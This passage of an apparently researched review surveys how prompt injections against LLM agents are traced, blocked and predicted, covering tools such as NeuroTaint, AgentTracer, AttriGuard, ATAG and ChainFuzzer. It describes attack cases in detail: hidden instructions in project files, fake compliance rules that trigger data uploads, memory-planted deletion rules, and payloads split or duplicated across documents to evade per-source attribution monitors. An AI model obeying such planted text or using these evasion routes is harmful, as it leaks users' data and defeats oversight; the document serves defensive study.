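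Criminals have targeted coding assistants in a similar way. Expert Insights' *TrapDoor Crypto Stealer Targets AI Developers in Coordinated Campaign* (2026) describes more than 34 malicious software packages that the security company Socket discovered in May. The attackers planted instructions in invisible characters in the files that Claude Code and Cursor read as standing guidance for a project. Like a saved memory, such a file can affect every later session. The OECD's incident entry, *TrapDoor Malware Exploits AI Coding Assistants to Steal Crypto and Credentials* (2026), which carries an AI-generated summary, attributes credential thefts to hijacked assistants. The planted files show that the attackers tried to hijack assistants, but not that the assistants obeyed, and a malicious package can steal credentials without an assistant.

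## Tracing an attack back to its source

When an agent has sent private data to a stranger, its operator needs to find the content that caused the leak. The hostile page or email may still be in a mailbox or memory store where another run could read it, and the same attack may have caused other actions that nobody has noticed. A log of tool calls shows what the agent did and in what order, but not which text led to each call. Researchers recover those links by building a provenance graph, a record of which content influenced which later step of a run. The graph shows the route one attack took, while edge weights estimate how often attacks succeed by that route.

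### Three ways content reaches a harmful action

Ordinary taint tracking follows marked data through fixed operations, but a language model has no fixed operations to follow. Cai and colleagues divide the data flows that are hard to track this way into three kinds.

In the first case, content reappears at the sink in different words. A research assistant reads a web page with a hidden instruction to rewrite a confidential patient note in an analyst's style and include it in the memo. The finished memo describes the patient's lung cancer and treatment, but a search for copied text finds nothing because no sentence in the memo matches the page.

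In the second, content changes a decision without reappearing. An agent normally searches the web for material and passes it to a tool that runs code. A poisoned search result contains a fake compliance rule requiring all results to be sent to an outside address first, so the agent calls an upload tool instead and sends its own research there. This example doesn't fit perfectly, because the attacker's address appears in both the search result and the upload call, where a text search could find it. The earlier example of an agent that emails Alice or Bob depending on a page's language fits better.

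In the third kind, the agent stores content in one session and uses it in another. On day 1, it saves a confidential revenue forecast of $84.6 million to memory. On day 4, the user asks for an operations report, and the agent retrieves the forecast and includes it. The log of the second session starts with a routine memory lookup and contains no trace of the original document. This kind overlaps with the other two, because the retrieved text must still either reappear in the call or change the decision, but it also requires the tracker to keep a record of where the text came from.

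### How NeuroTaint reconstructs a path

NeuroTaint, the tool that Cai and colleagues built, looks for all three kinds of flow after a run finishes. It first builds a provenance graph in which each node is a tool call and each edge is labeled with the source of the content. When the agent writes to memory, NeuroTaint stores the labels with the text and restores them when the agent retrieves the text. This works only if the operator installed NeuroTaint before the attack, since otherwise there are no labels to restore.

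For each call to a sink, NeuroTaint compares the call's arguments with every source whose label reaches it. It uses four tests, starting with the cheapest:

1. It looks for a unique token that it had added to the source text, much like the tokens in Wang's relay experiment.
2. It finds the longest sequence that occurs in the same order in both texts, and reports a match if this covers at least 15% of the shorter one.
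3. It uses a small model to turn each text into a vector that represents its meaning, and reports a match if the cosine similarity of the two vectors is at least 0.60.
4. It splits the source into short passages and compares each one separately, because one hostile paragraph has little effect on the vector for a long page.

If all four tests fail, NeuroTaint uses a language model to predict whether the agent would still have made the call if the source had been neutral. It replaces the source with a placeholder such as "No relevant information found" and gives the model both versions of the history. The model outputs yes or no, along with its confidence.

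NeuroTaint may not rerun the agent. Cai and colleagues describe one case as querying the agent again, but in their published prompt a judge predicts what the agent would do. Such predictions can be poor. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports that the best models identified the responsible step only about 14% of the time on Who&When, a benchmark of failures in multi-agent systems. NeuroTaint's judge should do better because it has the easier task of answering yes or no about one named source. Cai and colleagues don't compare the judge's answers with real reruns.

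### What the TaintBench scores mean

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, a benchmark of 400 scenarios that they built across 20 agent frameworks. The source is meant to influence the sink in only half of the scenarios. NeuroTaint found 187 of these 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of real flows found), was 0.928, against 0.522 for FIDES, an earlier system.

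The comparison is weak evidence about FIDES. FIDES did worse than a tool that raised an alarm in every scenario, which would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667. But it was designed to enforce security policies while an agent runs, not to reconstruct flows afterwards. An enforcer may be right to stop untrusted material from reaching a sink before anyone knows whether it had influence, but TaintBench counts that as a false alarm. FIDES also raised no alarms in any of the 80 scenarios from four frameworks, including both browser agents, which may mean that the adapted version didn't work there.

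The tools performed almost equally on two older benchmarks. Their F1 scores were 0.994 and 0.993 on the basic version of InjecAgent, and both scored 0.760 on a subset of ToolEmu. These benchmarks label unsafe actions but not flows, so they can't show whether NeuroTaint identifies the right source.

NeuroTaint's own score may also overstate how well it would do in practice. TaintBench includes 14 scenarios in which the agent's output is on the same topic as the source but doesn't come from it, and NeuroTaint raised a false alarm in all 14. These scenarios make up only 7% of the negative ones, but the proportion could be much higher in ordinary work, because an agent that reads five articles about a company and writes a report on it will produce text that resembles all five.

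Another problem is that Cai and colleagues used a similarity threshold of 0.60 for ordinary comparisons but 0.95 for what they call "safe-control policies". If these are the policies for the benchmark's negative scenarios, the higher threshold made NeuroTaint less sensitive where any alarm would count as an error, and its true false-alarm rate would be higher than reported.

NeuroTaint's recall fell from 0.935 to 0.547 when Claude Opus 4.6 ran the agent instead of GPT-4.1-mini. NeuroTaint may not have missed more flows, because the labels describe what each scenario was designed to do. If Opus ignored the hostile text, the scenario still counts as a miss.

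Opus was more useful as a second reviewer. Of the 203 scenarios NeuroTaint had flagged, it rejected all 16 false alarms and kept 179 of the 187 correct ones. Its instructions warned about harmless overlaps in topic and told it to treat the benchmark's test markers as dangerous, so it may do worse on real logs.

### Working backward from a suspicious call

Matching text is of little use when a harmful call has no arguments. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to download a software release from a website and upload it to GitHub. An instruction on the release page makes the agent register the attacker's login key, read the user's email, verify the GitHub account and finally clear its own working memory. The agent also continues the upload, so the log mixes harmful and legitimate calls. Suppose an auditor notices only that the memory is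 empty. To find and revoke the attacker's key, the auditor needs to trace the call that cleared the memory back to the page, but that call contains no text to compare with the page.

Their tool, AgentTracer, starts from the suspicious call and works in four steps:

1. It finds the user request that preceded the call and takes the part of the log between them.
2. It builds a graph of decisions. The nodes are the user's request and the things the agent obtained or created, such as web pages, emails and files. Each edge is a tool call, running from whatever prompted it to whatever it produced. A language model works out what prompted each call from the reasoning the agent wrote before making it.
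3. It compares each call with what the user authorised.
4. It follows the unauthorised calls backward from the suspicious one until it finds no earlier one. If this path begins at outside content, AgentTracer reports that content as the source of an injection. If not, it treats the deviation as the agent's own mistake.

The third step is difficult because users rarely spell out everything they permit. AgentTracer fills the gaps from a knowledge base covering 11 types of operation. For example, a user might ask the agent to check a payroll spreadsheet and, if the total exceeds $1 million, to send only a summary to an outside auditor. AgentTracer uses the knowledge base to infer that the agent may locate and read the file first. It would mark a call as unauthorised if the agent sent the whole spreadsheet, sent the summary to anyone else or sent it when the total did not exceed $1 million.

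Yao and colleagues tested AgentTracer on 600 logs of successful attacks, half from each of two benchmarks. They hid these among five months of ordinary Codex logs, which contained 1,800 user requests and 9,000 tool calls. In 94.17% of cases, AgentTracer identified the exact log line where the hostile content entered. On average, 93.56% of the calls in its reconstructed attack paths belonged to the attack, and the paths included 90.25% of the attack's calls.

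The test was less demanding than 9,000 background calls might suggest, because AgentTracer had a known kind of call to look for and discarded nearly all of the log before analysing the rest. Yao and colleagues also tried a version in which a language model analysed the whole history. It found the entry point in 89% of cases, compared with 91% for the full tool on the same sample, but used about 50% more tokens. The background calls therefore mainly increased the amount of computation the search needed.

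The legitimate calls between the attack's steps were a bigger obstacle. When Yao and colleagues replaced the decision graph with one that linked each call to the next, accuracy fell from 91% to 74%. When they replaced the structured authorisation check with a model's direct judgment, accuracy fell to 64%.

In a comparison on 100 attacks, AgentTracer found the entry point in 94% and the best rival found it in 76%. *ARGUS* found it in 70%, as did Codex when asked to read the logs directly. NeuroTaint detected 98% of the attacks but found the entry point in only 40%. The low figure fits its trouble with overlapping topics, since a tool that matches by resemblance can easily pick the wrong page. Yao and colleagues had to rebuild some of the rival tools from their published descriptions, so the original versions might do better.

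AgentTracer needs a record of the agent's reasoning, which not every operator has. The drop to 74% roughly indicates its accuracy without one. The reasoning can also mislead, as He et al. warn, because a compromised model may invent a justification for a harmful action. AgentTracer reduces this risk by checking that each decision it extracts corresponds to a real tool call, but this check doesn't show that the stated reason was the true one.

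On 100 logs without attacks, AgentTracer wrongly marked 13 of 369 legitimate steps (3.5%) as unauthorised. It also marked 25 steps where the agent had departed from the request by itself. Yao and colleagues did not run the backward trace on these logs, so we don't know how often it would wrongly trace the agent's own mistakes to a harmless web page.

AgentTracer would also treat some hostile content as authorised. If the user tells the agent to pay the bill in a file, AgentTracer lets the file supply the payee and the amount. An attacker who can edit the file can change the payee, and the payment would still count as authorised.

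### Testing a call before it runs

AttriGuard, which He and colleagues introduced in March 2026, applies a causal test while the agent is still running. It starts from the idea that outside content should inform the agent's actions without directing them. For a proposed tool call c, they define the control effect as

CE(c) = log p(c) − log p₀(c),

where p(c) is the probability that the agent proposes c after reading the outside content, and p₀(c) is the probability if that content could supply facts but had no power to steer. A large value means that the content is driving the call.

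Nobody can calculate p₀ exactly, so AttriGuard approximates the comparison by querying the agent a second time. A language model first rewrites everything the tools have returned. It turns code-like structures into plain sentences and commands into third-person statements. For example, an order to send a report becomes a statement that the text contains an instruction to send one. A stricter setting also weakens claims that an action is necessary. The agent then chooses its next action again, using the rewritten history. He and colleagues call this a shadow run.

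The shadow run keeps the agent's earlier actions unchanged, because if it started from the beginning, small differences in planning would accumulate and legitimate calls would fail to match. But an action in this scheme can include the agent's written reasoning. If the agent has already adopted the attacker's goal in its reasoning, the shadow run may include that reasoning unchanged. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that handles this by blanking out the agent's reasoning from the point where the agent read the suspicious text.

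Finally, AttriGuard compares the two sets of calls. It blocks a call if the shadow run doesn't use the same tool, and allows it if both the tool and the arguments match. If only the arguments differ, another model decides whether the call is consistent with the user's task.

On AgentDojo, none of the four fixed types of attack succeeded against AttriGuard with any of the four agent models. Without it, the most effective attack succeeded 33% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash. Adding AttriGuard raised the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 58% to 67% with Gemini, but lowered it from 60% to 54% with Llama 3.3 70B. The average time per task roughly tripled, from 11 to 32 seconds with Gemini.

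He and colleagues also gave an adaptive attacker 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. Against AttriGuard, the attacker succeeded in four cases with Gemini (6.56%) and six with Llama (9.84%), compared with 18 to 50 cases against three other defences on Gemini. Raising the limit to 500 attempts did not help against AttriGuard. The attacks that beat it all tried to make the agent visit a particular website, by mentioning that more information was available there. A helpful agent might follow such a hint even after AttriGuard has removed every trace of a command.

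This failure shows that the test can't detect an attack whose goal looks like a sensible step in the user's task, because the content then doesn't need to direct the agent.

### Influence is not permission

*Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) argues that such tests measure the wrong thing. Suppose a user asks an agent to transfer money to Alice, and the agent looks up Alice's account number with a banking tool. The tool's output strongly influences the transfer, as it should. A test that looks only for outside influence may treat this like an attack.

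They tested this on a measure from CausalArmor. Kim and colleagues score the influence of a piece of text X on a proposed call Y as

Δ(X) = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X),

where C is the full context. They divide the score by the length of the call, and in the basic version they raise an alarm if any untrusted text scores higher than the user's request.

Ahad and colleagues built 24 pairs of cases. The two cases in each pair had the same authorised action, but in one the user supplied a necessary value, such as the account number, and in the other a legitimate tool supplied it. Getting the value from the tool made the action look more like an attack in all 24 pairs. When a Llama model did the scoring, this harmless change shifted the score by 1.18 on average, more than the 0.53 difference between unauthorised and authorised actions. A threshold strict enough to avoid every false alarm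 caught 12 of 48 unauthorised actions.

They also tested AttriGuard on matched authorised and unauthorised actions, with 240 attempts of each. It blocked 47.1% of the authorised actions and 36.3% of the unauthorised ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 36 points more blocking of authorised actions to 15 points more blocking of unauthorised ones. The test therefore doesn't show that AttriGuard blocks authorised actions more often in these cases, but it also gives no evidence that AttriGuard can distinguish the two.

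The problem lay mostly in the shadow run. In 138 of the 240 unauthorised attempts, it produced exactly the same call, so AttriGuard allowed the call without further review. This happened in only 70 of the authorised attempts. The rewriting apparently left enough of the hostile text's influence to produce the same call in the shadow run, though Ahad and colleagues don't establish the cause. The model that reviews differing arguments blocked 85% of the unauthorised calls that reached it and 66% of the authorised ones.

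AttriGuard did better in complete runs than in the matched cases. On 14 ordinary tasks with conflicting outside text, it cut the unauthorised outcome from 17 of 70 complete runs to 2 of 70. The researchers wrote the agent's actions for the matched cases, while in complete runs the agent chose its own and could recover after a block. The agent reached the authorised outcome in 12 of the 13 runs where AttriGuard had blocked an unauthorised call, but in none of the nine runs where AttriGuard had blocked an authorised one.

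AgentTracer's authorisation check deals with this problem more directly, because it treats a lookup that the user's task requires as permitted, no matter how much the lookup influences the next call. But the result then depends on how well a model interprets the user's request.

### When two sources act together

Yao and colleagues divide tracing methods into three groups. Dependency methods follow recorded links between steps. Attribution methods score how much each piece of text contributed to a call. Counterfactual methods change or remove some text and check whether the call still happens. CausalArmor belongs to the last two groups because it calculates its scores by removing text.

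The groups differ most when an attack uses two sources. An attacker may split an instruction between two documents so that each is harmless alone, which *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) calls a multi-payload injection, or may plant the complete instruction in both. Suppose the agent makes the harmful call in 90% of runs when it reads both documents and never when it reads neither. The table shows three ways to score each document.

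| Score for each document | Call needs both documents | Either document is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the call with this document alone | 0% | 90% |
| Fall in probability when this document is removed | 90 points | 0 points |
| Shapley value | 45 points | 45 points |

Removing one document at a time gives each document full credit for a split attack, so the scores add up to 180 points for an effect of 90. It gives neither document any credit for a duplicated attack, as with the two identical emails in the section on the agent graph. CausalArmor scores text this way, so an attacker might evade it by planting the same instruction on two pages that the agent is likely to read. NeuroTaint also neutralises one source at a time. According to its paper, it reports both sources when they jointly cause a call, which should work for a split attack, but its counterfactual test would identify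 neither source of a duplicated one.

The Shapley value, from game theory, is a source's average contribution over every order in which the sources could be added. For documents A and B, with v the probability of the call given the documents listed,

φ(A) = ½[v(A) − v(nothing)] + ½[v(A and B) − v(B)].

This divides the credit fairly in both cases, but it gives the same answer for both, so the operator can't use it to decide whether deleting one document is enough, as it is for a split attack, or whether both must go because the attack is duplicated. An analyst can tell the two cases apart by also testing each document alone.

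The exact calculation has to evaluate every combination of sources (1,024 for ten sources), so tools evaluate only a sample. Even then, *AttnTrace* (2025) reports that TracLLM, a tool built to speed up such methods, takes hundreds of seconds to trace one response.

AttriGuard avoids the problem by weakening all the outside content at once. The shadow run therefore includes no outside document at full strength, whether one or two of them caused the call. But the result is only a decision about the call, and it doesn't identify which document the operator should delete.

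A dependency graph can keep both documents because it records links whether or not either document was necessary, but it usually keeps harmless documents too. AgentTracer lets a decision have several sources, so it could in principle trace a split attack to both documents if the agent's reasoning mentioned them. This remains untested because every attack in its main tests had a single entry point.

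### Rerunning the agent

The most direct way to test whether something in an agent's history caused its behaviour is to change it and run the agent again. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that any claim about what caused an agent's behaviour should rest on such a test, or on a method checked against one. A judge that reads a transcript can't reliably distinguish a cause from something that merely happened at the same time.

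A single rerun is not enough, because agents behave partly at random. An agent that makes a call in 60% of identical runs will omit it in 40% of reruns even if nothing has changed. So Shah reruns the agent many times from each step and compares how often the bad outcome occurs. The agent became committed to the outcome at the last step where choosing again still changes it. In Shah's example, a customer's message tells the agent to issue a full refund. The agent commits itself when it decides to follow the instruction, one step before it calls the refund tool. Shah checked the method only on small artificial models with known causes, where it found the right step.

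Reruns also have to start from the same state as the original, and agreement among reruns doesn't show that they do. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, then continued from each using a fixed program in place of a model. Five copies restored from the same saved state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The copies differed because the saved files left out the random number generator's position. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored that too, every copy matched the original.

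The final scores were the same in every condition, so checking only the outcomes would have missed the error. If another company hosts the model, an investigator may be unable to reproduce a run exactly and would then have to compare the results of many runs.

An attack may also have changed the agent's environment. If the agent has already registered the attacker's key, removing the hostile page from its history doesn't undo the registration. The agent is left with a key that nothing in its history explains, which could not have happened without the attack. To measure the page's full effect, the investigator has to restart the run from a point before the agent read the page.

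## Finding attack paths from the design, before deployment

Before release, a developer has no attack to trace, but can use the agent's code, settings and list of tools to draw an attack graph, which shows the sequences of steps an attacker could take to reach a goal. Security engineers have drawn such graphs of office networks for about two decades. A graph drawn from the design only separates links whose edge weight (described earlier) must be zero from links whose weight might not be. Several research groups have since run agents along the predicted paths, and the results show how much the graph leaves undetermined.

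### Reading the links from code

The analyst lists the agent's components, tools, data flows and permissions, marks the sources and sinks, and searches for paths between them. Finding the links is the hard part. In an ordinary program, one function calls another by name, but in an agent program a setting often creates the link, and the model decides later whether to use it.

*AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a research agent that can search the web and hand work to a second agent, which can send email once a person approves. A hostile web page could influence an email through these two agents, even though no line of code passes a search result to the email tool.

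The AgentFlow tool reads such settings in programs built with any of five common frameworks. It reports a risk when data can flow from a prompt to an agent that can call a sensitive tool and supply that tool's arguments. Of 5,399 GitHub projects, 238 (4.4%) had at least one such path.

AgentFlow can't predict whether the research agent will hand anything over, so its graph includes every step the program allows. A path in the graph is therefore weak evidence of danger, and a missing path is better evidence of safety only if the graph has all the links. On a sample of 60 projects, AgentFlow found 1,222 data-flow links, while two earlier tools found none because they did not model data flow.

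### Chaining weaknesses by rule

*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) adapts MulVAL, a program that builds attack graphs for computer networks. The analyst describes a system as a list of facts, and MulVAL applies rules for what an attacker can do when certain conditions hold. One rule's conclusion can be a condition of another, so the rules join separate weaknesses into a path.

One of the two examples is a trip planner with three agents, all running on GPT-4o mini. The facts cover which agent reads the user's request, which agents pass output to each other, which has internet access, and which lacks a safeguard. Three rules then apply to these facts.

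| Agent | What the rule concludes | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| City selection | An attacker can inject instructions | It reads the user's request, its model is vulnerable to injected links, and nothing filters its input |
| Travel research | An attacker can make it exceed its task | An attacker can inject instructions into the agent before it, its model is vulnerable to malicious outside interactions, and it has internet access |
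| Itinerary | It can give the user false information | It writes the final output, an attacker can make the agent before it exceed its task, and its model is vulnerable to malicious retrieved content |

In the matching attack, the request contains an instruction to rely on a particular blog. Hidden text on the blog praises a restaurant at coordinates the attacker chose, and the itinerary sends the traveller there.

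Under these rules, the attack starts in the user's request, which the usual attacker can't edit. If the developer filters the first agent's input, the first rule no longer applies and the whole path disappears from the graph. The research agent could still come across the hostile blog in an ordinary search, but no rule covers that case.

ATAG ranks attack paths using success rates from a database that Gandhi and colleagues compiled. The database had 44 records on 37 model versions, drawn from three papers and the team's own attacks. One record gives a 64% success rate for planting a malicious file in the document store of a system running an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

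ATAG scores a step by multiplying together the scores of all the step's conditions and the score of the rule. If several rules lead to the same result, it uses the highest score. For example, if the three weaknesses in the trip planner had success rates of 60%, 50% and 40%, and every other score was 1, the path would score 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.12.

This formula can give the wrong result even when every rate is correct. The other example is an email responder, in which an orchestrator directs agents that fetch, categorise, prioritise and answer messages. Under the published rules, leaking the user's data takes six steps. If each step worked half the time, independently of the others, the attack would succeed in 0.5⁶, or 1.6%, of runs. ATAG's formula gives 0.5¹⁰, or 0.1%, because it counts some steps more than once. It counts the injection of the orchestrator four times, because several later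 steps depend on it directly or through another step, and it counts the fetching of the hostile email twice.

ATAG scores individual agents too, by multiplying an agent's number of connections by the success rates for its model. Every agent in the email responder uses the same model, so their scores differ only because of their connections. The paper's list of facts gives the categoriser four connections and the drafter three, so the categoriser ranks higher, although the drafter is the agent that sends the replies.

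Gandhi and colleagues publish no computed scores for either application, and their database has no success rate for one of their own attacks on the email responder. They also wrote the rules with these two attacks in mind. Their evaluation shows that ATAG can represent a known attack, but it doesn't test whether ATAG can find a new one.

### Driving the agent down each path

*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) tested predicted paths by running them. The study covered 20 popular open-source agent applications with a total of 998 tools, using GPT-5.1 as the agents' model.

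Their program, ChainFuzzer, starts at the sinks, which are dangerous operations such as running a command or querying a database. It found 199 tools whose inputs could reach one. It then works backward to the tools that could supply those inputs, either directly or through a saved file or record. One resulting chain of tools searches the web for a software patch, downloads it, saves it and runs it. A language model discards chains that make no sense as a task, and 2,388 remained after this step. The researchers checked 200 of these by hand and found every link correct in 183.

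The agents often failed to follow even these chains. For each of 200 chains, a language model wrote a request telling the agent which tools to use and in what order. The agents completed the chain in 27.05% of runs. ChainFuzzer then compared the failed runs with the intended chain and repaired the request, for instance by adding a step to create a missing file, which raised the completion rate to 95.45%.

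In the last stage, ChainFuzzer adds hostile content and varies its form if the model refuses it. It confirmed 365 vulnerabilities, 302 of which needed more than one tool, in 19 of the 20 applications. Without the repaired requests, it found 96.

The user was the attacker in 225 of the 365 cases. In the other 140, which are the ones relevant to indirect injection, the hostile text came from outside content such as a web page. These cases don't show how often such an attack would work in practice, because ChainFuzzer had already tuned the user's request to make the agent follow the right chain. An attacker who can only edit a web page can't control what the user asks. Even the 27.05% comes from requests that spelled out the chain, so ordinary requests would probably make an agent follow any particular chain less often.

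### Adding weaknesses and safeguards to the graph

*AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts more information into the graph before testing. Its nodes are parts of the agent's code, such as functions and tools. It labels each node with weaknesses from public databases, weaknesses that Claude Code finds in the code, and safeguards such as permission checks. It then searches for paths from an entry point to a critical operation and merges those that repeat the same attack.

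For each remaining path, a language model writes an attack meant to get past its safeguards, along with a conversation of up to five turns to deliver the attack. AgentLens runs the agent and checks for a security violation that the researchers defined in advance. Experts then review the findings. The table gives the results for five open-source coding agents.

| Agent | Nodes with a weakness | Paths tested | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
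|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | 60 | 19 | 8 |
| MetaGPT | 83 | 12 | 6 |
| Goose | 303 | 12 | 12 |
| Cline | 58 | 16 | 8 |
| Roo-Code | 31 | 11 | 10 |

Of the 70 paths, 44 (62.86%) led to a confirmed vulnerability, and 12 of these vulnerabilities now have entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. The number of weak nodes did not reliably predict the number of working attacks. Roo-Code had the fewest weak nodes but the second-most confirmed vulnerabilities.

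AgentLens also found 15 of 20 known flaws in OpenClaw, another open-source agent, with no false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6, the model AgentLens runs on, found at most two of them by itself, so the model's memory of published flaws can't explain most of the result.

Two earlier tools, AgentFuzz and Agent Audit, did worse than AgentLens. On Langflow, a program for building AI applications, AgentLens confirmed 11 vulnerabilities. AgentFuzz, which tests agents with single messages, confirmed three, and Agent Audit, which only analyzes the code, confirmed none. On Aider, AgentFuzz identified 171 call chains leading to 44 sinks. After the researchers removed the irrelevant chains, it generated 30 test messages, none of which reached a sink.

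The 62.86% is the share of paths that an auditor could make work, not an attack success rate. In one Aider case, a README file presents an internal cloud address as a documentation page. Aider fetches the address without checking whether it is internal, but only after the user confirms. AgentLens also wrote the user's side of the conversation, and its simulated user asked Aider to fetch the address. Some of the other published flaws don't involve an outsider's text. In two of the 12, the harmful input came from the user, and another was an unencrypted login step.

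The 26 paths that failed may still be unsafe, since a better attack might work. Lv and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how many vulnerabilities in the five agents remain undiscovered.

### Paths that point to the wrong component

A predicted attack path can match a real attack even when the prediction is wrong about which component is weak. In *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied skills, which are packages of instructions and code that users install to extend an agent. They scanned all 48,682 skills in ClawHub, the largest public registry, and flagged 848 in which text supplied by the agent might reach an operation that runs commands or code. They confirmed 315 of these by hand.

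They then ran 200 of the flagged skills with an agent based on GPT-4o mini and gave the agent hostile outside content. The attacker's code ran in 48.5% of cases, but almost always in the agent's own command shell, which interpreted the hostile text before the skill started. The attack reached a flaw in the skill itself in only 5.0% of cases.

The 5.0% is low partly because many of the flagged skills had no real flaw. If the sample resembled the full set, about 74 of the 200 had a real flaw, and the attack reached roughly one in seven of those. The flaws were easy to exploit. When the researchers fed hostile input straight to 22 flagged skills in a sandbox, 21 of the attacks worked.

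The researchers also replaced the shell with a tool that passes text to the skill literally and re-ran the successful attacks. Only the 5.0% still worked, so the shell's hardening gain is about 43 points. A graph of the skills' code would not have shown this, because the shell belongs to the agent that runs them. A newer model than GPT-4o mini might copy hostile text into a command less often, but the shell would still interpret any that it received.

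Alerts about outdated software were even less informative. Text from the agent could reach the vulnerable function in only 3.0% of the skills that depended on a package with a known vulnerability.

### Joining the design to a run

*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines an agent's design with a record of what the agent did. Its graph, Agent-BOM, has a static layer of models, prompts, tools, skills and stored memory, and a runtime layer of inputs, goals, reasoning, decisions and actions. Links between the layers record, for example, which decision selected which tool. An audit rule specifies where to start, how to trace the cause backward and the effects forward, and which conditions count as a violation.

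The researchers staged four attacks on OpenClaw, running on GPT-5, to cover the ten risks on a list from the security foundation OWASP. In one, the attacker disguises a deletion command as a maintenance rule. The agent saves the rule to memory, later retrieves it, and deletes its own workspace. In another, a skill that appears to report the weather contains code that steals files. The static layer holds the skill's code, and the runtime layer shows the harmless weather request that led the agent to run it.

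Agent-BOM reconstructed all four attacks, but the evaluation gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate, so it doesn't show how Agent-BOM would perform on ordinary logs. Like the log-based graphs in the previous section, Agent-BOM works mainly after the agent has run. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) classes it as runtime reconstruction that complements static analysis. Before deployment, only the static layer exists, but a developer could fill in the runtime layer from test runs and see which of the possible paths the agent takes.

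### Reachability and measured influence

A diagram of connections also leaves out how each step behaves. In *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 783 bugs from 13 agent-building frameworks. About a quarter, such as loops with no exit, were visible from the connections alone. The rest, such as two parallel steps overwriting the same value, depended on what the steps did. These bugs were design mistakes, not attacks, so the proportion may differ for security flaws.

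The model's behaviour matters most for attacks, but a database can't describe it as reliably as it can describe the behaviour of ordinary software. An exploit for one version of a web server will usually work on other copies of that version, so MulVAL can treat the vulnerability as a fact about the software. A model's response depends on the wording of the attack and on everything else in its context. For example, Opus 5 nearly always rejected forged files but often accepted a weaker model's report of them.

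ATAG multiplies several such rates, each from a different system, so its scores are at best a guide to which paths to test first. The tests also need ordinary user requests, because requests tuned to reach the sink, as in ChainFuzzer, can make a path the agent would take once in a thousand runs look as common as one it takes every day.

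## Where to place a defence in the graph

Several paths from untrusted content to a harmful action can meet at one component. A defence there may therefore lower the attack success rate (ASR) more than a defence at an earlier component, even if the earlier one lets through the most hostile content.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a stranger's text can make an email assistant send a hostile message by two routes. On one, an input parser extracts the text of a new email and passes it to the model, which may obey it. On the other, the assistant saves notes about the email to memory, and the model reads and obeys them in a later session. Both routes end at a check on outgoing messages. The numbers are invented:

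- The parser passes on 80% of hostile texts, and the model obeys 25% of those.
- The memory write keeps 50% of hostile texts, and the model later retrieves and obeys 60% of those.
- The send check lets through 50% of hostile messages.

The parser route succeeds in 10% of runs (0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5) and the memory route in 15% (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5). If the attacker tries both and the routes succeed independently, the attack success rate is 1 − 0.9 × 0.85, or 23.5%.

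| Component | Pass-through | ASR if its pass-through is halved | ASR if it stops everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input parser | **80%** | 19.3% | 15% |
| Memory write | 50% | 16.8% | 10% |
| Send check | 50% | **12.1%** | **0%** |

The parser has the highest pass-through, but improving it helps least because the memory route stays open. Even a perfect parser would leave an ASR of 15%, while a send check twice as good as the current one would leave 12.1%. The ASR would also rise most if the send check failed. It would reach 44% if the send check let everything through, compared with 37% for the memory write and 25.6% for the parser.

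A late check protects only the routes that cross it. If the assistant can also open web addresses, an attacker may get it to put private data into an address it opens, which bypasses the send check. In graph theory, a cut is a set of edges that every path from source to sink must cross. A defence that covers only part of a cut leaves the routes through the rest open. The send check also leaves the hostile note in memory, where it can cause other trouble.

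Late checks also often have less information. The parser receives the whole email and its sender, while the send check receives a proposed message and has to determine whether the user wanted it.

In *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, Kashyap, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested Argus (unrelated to the ARGUS described earlier), a defence that acts at about the last point where a computer can stop an action. Any local tool an agent uses must make a system call, a request to the core of the operating system, to open a file, start a program or connect to a network. Argus works out from the user's request what the task needs. It pauses a doubtful system call to check it before it takes effect. If the call fails the check, Argus kills only the process that made it, so the agent can carry on with the task.

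Argus lowered the attack success rate from 97.3% to 38.9% for GPT-5.1, from 55.9% to 27.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 56.8% to 36.9% for GLM-5.2, and from 8.1% to zero for Claude Opus 4.7. These rates are high partly because an attack counted as successful if it worked in any of five runs. Task completion fell by less than two points for every model. However, Argus raised an alarm in 27.9% of GLM-5.2's runs without an attack.

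The results also show a drawback of acting so late. Attacks that ran commands or stole credentials failed at least 73.3% of the time for every model. When the hostile text came from web pages, files or search results, attacks on the three models other than Opus failed only 20% to 46.7% of the time. Kashyap and colleagues attribute these lower rates to the system calls those attacks use, since ordinary tasks also read files and fetch pages constantly.

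### Defences against the captioner attack

Wu and colleagues tried several defences on their agent with an open-weight captioner, against which attacks had an ASR of 31%. In one prompt, they told GPT-4o to trust the screenshot over conflicting text and to ignore hostile instructions. In a stricter prompt, they told it to stop as soon as it noticed such a conflict or instruction. Neither prompt lowered the ASR. Having GPT-4o paraphrase the untrusted text lowered it to 27.5%. Over 200 tasks, that would be seven fewer successful attacks, a difference that chance could easily produce.

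The last defence was the consistency check described earlier, in which GPT-4o's own caption of each image overrides any text that disagrees. It cut the ASR to near zero.

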